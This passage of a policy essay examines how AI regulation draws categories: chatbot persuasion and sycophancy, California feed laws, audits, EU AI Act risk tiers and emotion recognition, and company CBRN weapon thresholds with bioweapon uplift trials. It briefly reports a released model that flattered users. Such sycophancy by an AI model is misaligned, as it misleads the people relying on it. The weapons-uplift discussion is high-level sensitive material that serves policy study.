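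In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the initial change remained. But the participants were paid, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. The experiments also tested political persuasion in adults, so the small effect of personalisation does not show that SB 976 is wrong to restrict personalised feeds for teenagers. Personal data may matter much more for keeping people watching than for changing their political views.

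### Could a law restrict the target?

Legislators could forbid particular targets, for example by barring companies from ranking minors' feeds by predicted viewing time. A ruling on SB 976 suggests that American courts might accept this. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what goes into a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment. On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of the law. According to Stanciuc, Davila accepted that removing self-harm content can express a value judgement. But he reasoned that a platform shows someone cat videos because an algorithm predicts they will watch, not because its managers think cats are good. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

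MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that the companies have appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, bases its objection on readers' rights instead. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues that the law stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users.

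If Davila's reasoning stands, a platform that ranked posts by civility might have more constitutional protection than one that ranked them by expected clicks. A ban on engagement ranking could then be easier to defend than an order to rerank hostile posts as Piccardi's team did. SB 976 does not distinguish between the two kinds of ranking, because its definition covers any feed built from a user's history.

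A ban on certain targets would still be hard to write and enforce. Companies combine many targets, keep the weight given to each one secret and change those weights often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each involving new training. A platform that could no longer reward viewing time could give more weight to replies and daily visits, which tend to rise with viewing time. A ban broad enough to prevent this, such as the clause that legislators removed from SB 243, might also cover a language tutor that reminds pupils to practise.

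Opponents can also argue that the measured effects are too small to justify such a law. A shift of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is modest, but it is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by two degrees or that one person in twenty moved by forty. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups they had planned to compare, such as Democrats and Republicans, but a few people in every group could still have reacted strongly. The Californian laws mainly concern compulsive use and self-harm among children, which none of these experiments measured.

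### Auditing the results

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by checking what a system does to its users instead of what its designers reward. The DSA already requires something like this of the largest platforms. According to Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, they must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their algorithms, give data to regulators and approved researchers, and undergo a yearly outside audit. California's SB 1119, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee described it in April 2026, also includes annual independent audits.

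Outsiders can do part of this work without seeing a company's ranking formula. Milli's team studied feeds and Piccardi's team reordered them, both through browser extensions that volunteers installed, and neither had to know the ranking weights. Milli's team did depend on Twitter's data interface to collect the chronological tweets. An auditor could test a chatbot for sycophancy by asking the same questions as two users with opposite opinions and counting how often the answers change to suit them. If the company changed its reward signals, the auditor could repeat the test.

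But an audit finds only the harms that someone thought to measure. OpenAI had evaluations, expert testers and a user trial, and still released the sycophantic model. Knowing the targets would help auditors choose their tests. For example, knowing about the new thumbs-up signal would have given them a reason to check for flattery, just as knowing that a feed rewards replies gives them a reason to look for anger. Disclosing the targets to auditors could therefore be worthwhile even if no law restricts the targets themselves. The disclosure would have to include the weights, which Article 27's plain-language summaries can leave out.

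Auditors also need measures they can interpret. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in distress, because the software got better at detecting it, or because the chatbot was making people feel worse. Randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot and comparing the results would separate these explanations much better. Companies already run such trials before a release to find out which version people prefer, and a regulator could require them to measure users' wellbeing too.

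## "High-risk": a list of sectors, and a definition that depends on the input

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use a provider designs and markets a system for. The Act doesn't sort systems by what they are optimised for either.

### Four tiers

The top tier consists of banned practices. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in education, and, since December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

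The high-risk tier, where most of the duties apply, includes regulated products and their safety components if existing EU law requires an independent body to check them. It also includes the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes sorting job applications, for example, but not most office uses of AI.

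The third tier imposes transparency duties. Users must be told they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark AI-generated content. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Most demand a document or an internal process, and only a minority directly concern risks specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. The count doesn't show how much each requirement protects people, but it suggests that the label's burden on companies is largely paperwork. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* quotes a 2021 estimate that compliance would cost a firm with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in its first year.

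The Act's *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but nobody has to estimate either to put a system in a tier. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system falls under Annex III because of its intended purpose alone. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change this, so a company can't avoid the high-risk label by adding cursory human review.

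### The exemption and the delay

Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
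- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

One example in the draft guidelines is visa-office software that scans applications, files the pages by type and marks exact duplicates. The exemption covers this software, but not if it also labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", because the labels could steer the official's decision. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their reliability, health or performance at work. Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies, then document their reasoning and register the system.

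According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter blames industry lobbying for the breadth of these exceptions. In its draft, the Commission interprets them narrowly. It treats several linked components that together influence a decision about someone as one system, even if some would qualify for the exemption on their own.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one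 of the standards for high-risk systems. The dates for the bans did not change, and eight of the bans have applied since February 2025.

### How many systems are high-risk?

The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. In March 2023, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) compared this estimate with real examples. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library, covering ten business functions such as marketing, logistics and human resources. It checked whether each was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. The Act's final text was still more than a year away, so appliedAI relied mainly on the Commission's 2021 draft, with the changes that the Parliament and the member states were then proposing.

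It classified 19 systems (18 percent) as high-risk, 44 (42 percent) as low-risk and 42 (40 percent) as unclear. One more was possibly illegal. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were high-risk, while in marketing and sales 13 of the 14 were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten were unclear. Depending on how authorities resolved the unclear cases, the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. Much of the doubt came from undefined terms, such as "safety component" and acting "on behalf of" a public authority.

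The study is a poor guide to current law. It did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges, and later texts classify some systems differently. appliedAI counted a bank's money-laundering detector as high-risk because it looks for crimes. Under the 2026 draft guidelines, an accounting firm that runs such a detector to meet its own legal obligations is not acting for the police, so its system is not high-risk, and the same reasoning would seem to cover the bank. appliedAI also counted as high-risk a program that detects cyberattacks on an energy organisation, but the draft guidelines exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

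*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer and larger study, used a language model and legal reviewers to assess 628 German start-ups. They could not classify 69 of the companies (11 percent), partly because the companies' websites did not explain the products in enough detail. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German start-ups. But the study gave each company the tier of its riskiest use, and the 628 companies had 2,451 uses in total. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, those would make up about 6 percent of all uses, which is within the Commission's range. The reviewers also did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption.

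### Different uses in one tier, similar uses in two

The draft guidelines give two very different examples of high-risk emotion recognition. One is a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" to show whether someone is likely to start a fight. The other is a smartwatch that tells its wearer, and nobody else, that he seems sad. A mistake by the camera could lead an officer to use force, which is much more serious than the unnecessary walk someone might take because the watch was wrong.

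The transparency tier covers an equally mixed set of systems. The Commission notes that the Act does not specifically class text-based AI companions as high-risk. A companion trained to keep lonely users talking is therefore normally subject to the same main requirement as a bot that gives a shop's opening hours, which is to make clear to users that it is a machine.

Similar systems can also end up in different tiers. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that predicts when a machine will need repair. The software may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine that counts as critical infrastructure. The difference is justified because a failure in the power supply can endanger many people.

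The treatment of loans is harder to defend. A system that judges whether a woman can repay a personal loan is high-risk. If she instead backs a loan to her own company and the bank runs the same check on her finances, the draft guidelines put the check outside the high-risk tier, because the company is the main beneficiary. Yet she might lose her savings in either case if the bank's judgement is wrong.

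### An employee's mood, from her voice and from her words

In emotion recognition, the tier can depend on the kind of data a system reads. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data, which is data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* counts anger and amusement as emotions, but not pain or fatigue. Counting how often a newsreader smiles is not emotion recognition unless the software also infers from the smiles that she is happy.

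Article 5(1)(f), as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, bans AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's February 2025 guidelines limited the ban to systems that use it. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that the guidelines' examples of systems outside the ban include those that infer emotions from written text.

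Suppose a call centre uses software to detect which employees lose patience with customers. The software measures the pitch, loudness and speed of an employee's voice, compares them with recordings that people have labelled "calm" or "angry", and reports that she is probably angry. Her supervisor receives an alert, and the employee loses a bonus after three alerts in a month. The EU AI Act prohibits this. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the Commission gives tracking the anger of call-centre staff through voice recognition as an example of a banned practice.

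The company then changes its software. A speech recognition program transcribes each call, and a language model labels the employee as probably angry based on the transcript. Her supervisor receives the same alert, and the employee loses the same bonus. On the Commission's reading, the ban no longer applies, because the model inferred her anger from text. The new software also falls outside the definition of an "emotion recognition system" in Article 3(39).

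The transcript version is probably still high-risk, because Annex III has a separate entry for managing workers. The company can't use the Article 6(3) exemption because the software profiles her. But the high-risk duties begin only in December 2027. Until then, the main limits on this version come from other laws, such as the GDPR.

Small changes to the example change the result. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the company doesn't share the data with its human resources staff, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports. If the employee answers customers by typing, the rhythm of her keystrokes is biometric data but the text she types is not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025).

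| Whose mood? | What does the software read? | What is it for? | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's | Voice | Alerts to a supervisor | Banned |
| Employee's | Typing rhythm | Alerts to a supervisor | Banned |
| Employee's | Transcript | Alerts to a supervisor | Probably high-risk, as worker management |
| Employee's | Voice | Her own training | High-risk |
| Customer's | Voice | Passing angry callers to a person | High-risk |
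| Customer's | Transcript | Passing angry callers to a person | Normally neither banned nor high-risk |

The boundary between voice and text is also less clear than it appears in the table. Transcription software might add notes such as "(raised voice)". Under the Act, detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition in itself, but using it to infer an emotion is. A model that relied on such notes would arguably be using biometric data, even though it read only text.

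The ban has another gap, because Article 3(39) covers emotions and intentions while Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban. A call centre could then be free to infer from an employee's voice that she intends to resign, which might affect her career more than an inference that she was angry.

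### Is a voice different enough from a transcript?

The different treatment would make sense if reading emotions from voices were much less accurate or much more intrusive than reading them from text. The Commission doubts the scientific basis of emotion recognition because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is inconsistent. These doubts apply to words too. "That's wonderful" can be sincere or furious, and some people become more polite as they get angrier. According to EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, emotion systems process text, audio and video in much the same way, by extracting features and comparing them with examples labelled by emotion. If the labels are wrong, the system will make errors in any of these media.

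A moderate difference in accuracy would not matter much anyway. Suppose an employee is angry in 20 of 1,000 calls, and the voice system flags 18 of them but also flags 10 percent of the other 980. The supervisor then gets 116 alerts, of which 98 (84 percent) are wrong. If the transcript system also flags 18 of the angry calls but halves the false alarm rate, 49 of its 67 alerts (73 percent) are still wrong. For most alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 1.8 percent.

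It would also be hard to find out whether a system that judges employees' emotions had failed. Levy and Perl want authorities to set a maximum failure rate for AI systems and test against it, as in aviation, where flight controls may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testers can see whether a car has braked, but to decide whether an employee was angry, they have to trust her own account or the opinion of people who listened to the call.

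A better argument for treating voices differently is that analysing them is more intrusive than analysing text. An employee can choose her words, and many call centres provide a script, but she can't easily keep a tremor out of her voice. A recording may also reveal her age, an illness or where she grew up. But text isn't harmless either. A company can store and search years of transcripts very cheaply, and GPT-4 guessed people's income and place of birth from ordinary Reddit posts.

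These differences could justify extra safeguards for voice recordings. They hardly justify banning one system when the other may be used to take away the same employee's bonus for the same supposed anger. Testing both kinds of system on the same calls would at least show which makes more mistakes.

Extending the ban to all text could make it too broad. It could then cover a program that warns an employee that her email sounds harsh, or one that summarises the mood of an anonymous staff survey. A ban on inferring emotions in order to evaluate individual employees would cover neither. The Commission's distinction is easier to enforce, since an inspector can quickly see whether a program takes in audio. But its guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge who followed the wording of Article 5(1)(f) could decide that the ban covers text.

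### The case for a list

A list of sectors is more predictable than a more direct test of harm, because a company can look up a purpose before it builds anything. The sectors also often have regulators who already know the business, such as banking supervisors. The EU has recently gone further in this direction for machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the July amendment moved machines to a sectoral approach because applying the AI Act and the machinery rules together might have led to overlaps.

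The third advantage is that the Commission can amend Annex III through delegated acts, without a full new law. It can also change the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption if the overall level of protection does not fall. This partly answers the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism, cited by Levy and Perl, that the tiers are predefined and inflexible. The Commission could use this power to add a text-based use to the high-risk list, but not to rewrite Article 3(39) or extend the ban.

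In practice, the list has been less predictable than its defenders suggest. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes the classification as complex and as requiring legal, technical and other expertise. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out in May, and its chapter on Annex III is more than 140 pages long. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A list of purposes also works better for a CV sorter than for a general product with hundreds of uses, and Gardhouse and colleagues found that agents are not necessarily high-risk.

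### Sorting by what the output decides

The Act could instead classify systems by what their output is used to decide about a person. Article 6(3) already does this in part, since it can exempt a listed system that doesn't materially influence decisions. But it can't add an unlisted system that influences them as much as a listed one does.

A broader rule would apply strict duties whenever an output evaluates an identifiable person and materially affects that person's job, pay, credit or liberty. The same duties would apply to both call-centre systems, because either can cost the employee her bonus. The bank's check on the company owner would be in the same tier as its check on an applicant for a personal loan. The police camera would stay in the high-risk tier, and the smartwatch would leave it as long as only the wearer saw the results.

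But this rule would miss other kinds of harm. A program that shuts down a failing water pump makes no decision about any particular person, and a companion chatbot can harm a user without deciding anything. Employees may suffer from constant monitoring even if their supervisor never acts on it. The EU would therefore still need its rules on safety components and some of its bans. The new rule would be most useful in areas such as employment, credit, education and policing, where the harm usually comes from a decision about someone.

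It would also be harder to apply in advance, because a provider knows whether its software takes in audio but may not know whether supervisors will act on the alerts. The draft guidelines suggest a way to avoid this problem by treating a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case as playing a decisive role, even if a person makes the final decision. General information, such as a reference to the relevant law, counts as preparatory. An alert that a named employee is angry is an evaluation of her, whether the software analysed her voice or her words.

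## "CBRN": four kinds of weapon under one threshold

While the EU's tiers depend mainly on intended purpose, AI companies' safety frameworks sort models by what someone could do with them, including things no provider intends. One of their main concerns is weapons that could kill many people, which companies often call by the military label "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Chemical weapons poison people, and biological ones spread disease. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

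During the Cold War, armies spoke of "NBC" weapons (nuclear, biological and chemical). Planners later added the "R", for radiological, as they worried more about terrorists obtaining radioactive material. The label suits soldiers and emergency crews because in all four cases they have to detect a hazard they may not be able to see, wear masks and protective suits, and decontaminate people and equipment. AI companies use the label when they try to stop a model from helping anyone make such a weapon, but the four kinds have much less in common in how they are made.

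### Three companies' thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, groups all four kinds of weapon together, as did the first version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was still in use in September 2026 according to the company's *Path to Astra*, has weapons thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons. The two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also name only these two kinds, although the company had added a CBRN threshold as recently as March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

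| Company | Weapons covered | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All four | Lower: people with low to medium resources could cause significant harm | Safeguards and a risk assessment before release |
| Google | All four | Higher: the same people could add to expected harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) and stronger protection of the weights |
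| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | "Critical": an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could make a biological one without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
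| Anthropic | Biological and chemical | Known weapons: significant help for people with, for example, a science degree | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls and stronger security |
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical | New weapons: a well-funded team would no longer need a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It reasoned that building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons.

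OpenAI still uses the old label, however, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. The framework puts all four kinds of weapon under one CBRN heading with three tiers of risk, but the upper two tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. If a model gave someone a great deal of help with a radiological weapon, the framework would have no suitable tier for that risk.

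Chemical weapons have a smaller version of this problem. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could get a lower risk rating than it should.

The companies also differ on how much harm counts. OpenAI's main framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, while its document for regulators, like California's law, starts at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore count only under the document for regulators. Google's lower threshold covers such attacks directly, so Google divides the label by severity, while the other two companies divide it by weapon.

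The requirements a threshold triggers can also depend on competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google considers other companies' weaker safeguards when it judges how much risk a release would add. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to keeping its existing protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

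### What stands in the way of each weapon

An AI model can supply knowledge and practical advice, but it can't supply controlled materials or hands-on skill. How much its help matters depends on which of these a would-be attacker lacks.

The main obstacles to building a nuclear weapon are physical. Governments guard fissile material closely, and a model that explained all the published physics would not make it easier to obtain. Controls on materials are also the main barrier to radiological weapons, whose harm would usually stay local. Much of the basic science of chemical weapons is public, but an international treaty restricts important ingredients, and making the weapons endangers whoever does it. Chemical agents don't multiply, so they harm only the people they reach.

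Biological weapons depend more on skill, and on equipment that many ordinary laboratories own. Much of that skill is tacit, learned more by practising and watching others than by reading. A disease that spreads from person to person can reach millions of people far from its release. But some diseases don't spread between people, so even "biological" covers very different risks.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, but its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

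A simple formula separates the obstacles:

P(success) = P(plan) × P(materials) × P(execution)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked. Suppose that AI doubles the chance of making a workable plan for two weapons, X and Y, and changes nothing else. The numbers are invented:

| Case | Plan | Materials | Execution | Successes per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X without AI | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 2 |
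| X with AI | 40% | 0.1% | 10% | 4 |
| Y without AI | 20% | 50% | 2% | 200 |
| Y with AI | 40% | 50% | 2% | 400 |

AI doubles the chance of success in both cases, so a study that reported only the ratio would show the same uplift for both. But AI adds two successes for X and 200 for Y, and the gap in harm would be wider if Y could spread from person to person. Google avoids this problem in principle by defining its higher threshold in terms of added expected harm. But to apply that threshold, somebody has to estimate every factor for every weapon.

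### Better plans, similar results in the laboratory

Uplift studies usually measure only one of these factors. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests, describes a trial that measured planning. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

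A trial that began a month later tested whether novices could carry out the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

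| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same task, among people who attended almost every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

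A single trial supports "no uplift", "modest uplift" or "faster progress", depending on the measure. The main result is also weak evidence of no effect, because only nine people completed the core sequence, which left the trial with about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

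Opus 4 was available in both trials, which makes the contrast with Anthropic's result more striking. A plan's score and a success rate at the bench are different quantities, so the ratios need not match. Still, the comparison shows that a good plan may be of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or don't know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

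The trial may also underestimate the danger. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the participants also had an easier job than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

More recent models have done well on written and computer-based tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship was highly capable in biology but not distinctly more so than its predecessors. These are still benchmark results, and in 2025 models that scored well on benchmarks did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

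"Novice" is a coarse label too. Half of the participants in the laboratory trial were studying or had studied a biological subject. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counted two groups as biology novices: ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, recruited for written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program, recruited for coding tasks. An English graduate and a programmer may need very different help, and we learn little from either about a trained virologist, who can spot a model's mistakes and use the rest of its answer.

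### Chatbots and biological design tools

Unlike chatbots, biological design tools are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. They propose new molecules or predict how molecules will behave, and scientists use them to develop medicines. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm, while design tools mainly raise the worst harm that skilled people could cause.

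A company's framework covers only that company's models, so it doesn't apply to a design tool that a university publishes. Many such tools also take far too little training compute to count as frontier models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

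The two kinds of tool are now converging. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test of whether OpenAI's general models can invent new methods for computational biology and another of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. OpenAI also offers a model specialised for the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2026) assesses it in the same biological and chemical category as the general models, but access to it is based on trust in the user.

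A general model that can choose and run a design tool combines both of Sandbrink's dangers, because it could let a less skilled person do some of what an expert can. A threshold based on the kind of tool would therefore have to cover the model together with any tools it can operate.

### Other ways to divide the threshold

Separate thresholds for each weapon would stop companies from judging chemical risks by biology tests. They would help less with nuclear weapons, because a company without access to classified information can't write a good test or judge the answers. Government laboratories could do both. Until they do, listing nuclear weapons under a CBRN threshold may suggest that a company has examined a danger it can't examine properly.

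Dividing the task into stages would show where a model's help makes a difference. OpenAI already tests five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A model can't help novices much with a stage they already complete 90 percent of the time, however well it scores. But if they complete a stage only 5 percent of the time, raising that to 10 percent could double their overall chance of success. Separate thresholds for each stage would be easy to evade, though, because an attacker could use one company's model for planning and another's for troubleshooting.

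Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their thresholds partly by the user's skill, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological tests for "High" and "Critical". The laboratory trial supports this split well, since help that is useless to a beginner may be valuable to an expert. But the wording is loose, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "High" could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. A threshold based on skill can determine which tests a company runs, but a chatbot usually can't check who is typing, so the company needs identity checks or restricted access to treat users differently.

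Combining four weapons, five stages, two levels of skill and two kinds of tool would produce 80 categories, which is too many. The 153-person trial was too small to give a conclusive result for even one of them.

### Reasons to keep one label

Many safeguards work the same way for all four kinds of weapon. Securing a model's weights protects against every misuse of them, and a company would gain little from building four separate systems to detect suspicious accounts, ban users and respond to new ways of getting round refusals. But each filter has to recognise a particular subject, and one that is too broad will block medical researchers or chemistry students.

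Secrecy is another reason for using one broad threshold. Publishing separate results for each weapon and stage might show an attacker which path was easiest and where a model's help was most useful. With one threshold, a company can announce that a model needs protection without explaining exactly why, but outsiders can't check whether it tested the right things.

A broad label also makes it easier to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. In July 2025, its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat the new agent as "High" for biology and chemistry. Waiting for a laboratory trial would have meant months of unprotected use, and the trial might have been inconclusive, as the one that summer largely was.

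Caution of this kind works less well as models improve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are also rated "High" for biology and chemistry, as ChatGPT agent was 16 months earlier. The rating can cover very different risks, as a cell in a risk matrix can. A company that gave every capable model the same rating would need other evidence to decide when its safeguards had become too weak.

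These reasons are all compatible with tests that are narrower than the safeguards. A company could protect all its capable models in the same way and still test chemistry separately from biology, and experts separately from novices. It could publish one overall rating and give the detailed results to a government body with security clearance, which could check that a "CBRN" rating was based on more than biology questions.

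## What finer categories cost

Splitting a label creates work, even when it produces far fewer than 80 categories. Lawmakers have to agree on the finer rule, companies have to work out which category they are in, and officials have to check the answers. Some companies will choose the wrong category, a few of them deliberately. Two American legal scholars, Colin Diver and Louis Kaplow, studied when such problems outweigh the benefits of a more precise rule. They wrote about law in general, long before legislators began to consider AI.

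### When detail is worth having

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three rules for deciding when airline pilots must stop flying. The first grounds every pilot at 60. The second grounds anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

Diver judges such rules by three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it easily, and congruent if its results match its purpose. The age limit is transparent but grounds many safe pilots. The "unreasonable risk" rule is short and seems to match its purpose, but two doctors could disagree about the same pilot. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but only after a lot of work on each pilot. Exceptions don't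 solve the problem. An exemption from the age limit for "reasonably healthy" pilots would be vague, and an exemption for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes would test the wrong thing.

Diver would add up each version's effects on compliance, on the number of cases the rule wrongly covers or misses, and on the cost of writing and applying it, then choose the version with the greatest net benefit. The best level of detail varies. If a wrong classification would do serious harm, flexible or intricate rules are usually better. If people can easily hide what they do, as with the unsafe transport of chemicals, simple rules are better because officials can enforce them more easily. Both conditions apply to AI, because missing a dangerous model could do serious harm and a company can easily hide what happens on its own computers.

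*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) also considers whether people will choose to learn a detailed rule. Detail is worth having only if the improvement in conduct is worth more than the cost of writing, learning and applying the rule. A later summary, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), gives the example of complex rules about which routes trucks may use for hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry such loads and will ignore the rules, while companies that carry them every week will study them. A long rulebook can therefore cost little if only the people who need it read it. High spending on compliance doesn't prove that a rule is too detailed, since spending may be high because the right choice for many companies depends on the details.

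This defence of detail is weaker when officials classify the cases. A company can ignore a distinction that makes no difference to it, but officials often can't tell in advance which cases a distinction will affect, so they have to investigate them all. Kaplow also warns that when people report on themselves, some will study a detailed rule only to decide what to report, without changing what they do. The EU's AI Act largely relies on companies to classify their own systems, so some of their spending on classification may improve only their paperwork.

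### The price of sorting

In the earlier example of 1,000 activities, ten of them dangerous, a duty on all of them had a net benefit of 1,990, compared with 4,960 for a duty on only the dangerous ten. That comparison assumed that sorting the activities was free. If sorting costs c per activity, the second figure falls to 4,960 − 1,000c, which is above 1,990 only if c is below 2.97. The duty costs 4 per activity, so sorting can cost almost three quarters as much as the duty and still be worthwhile.

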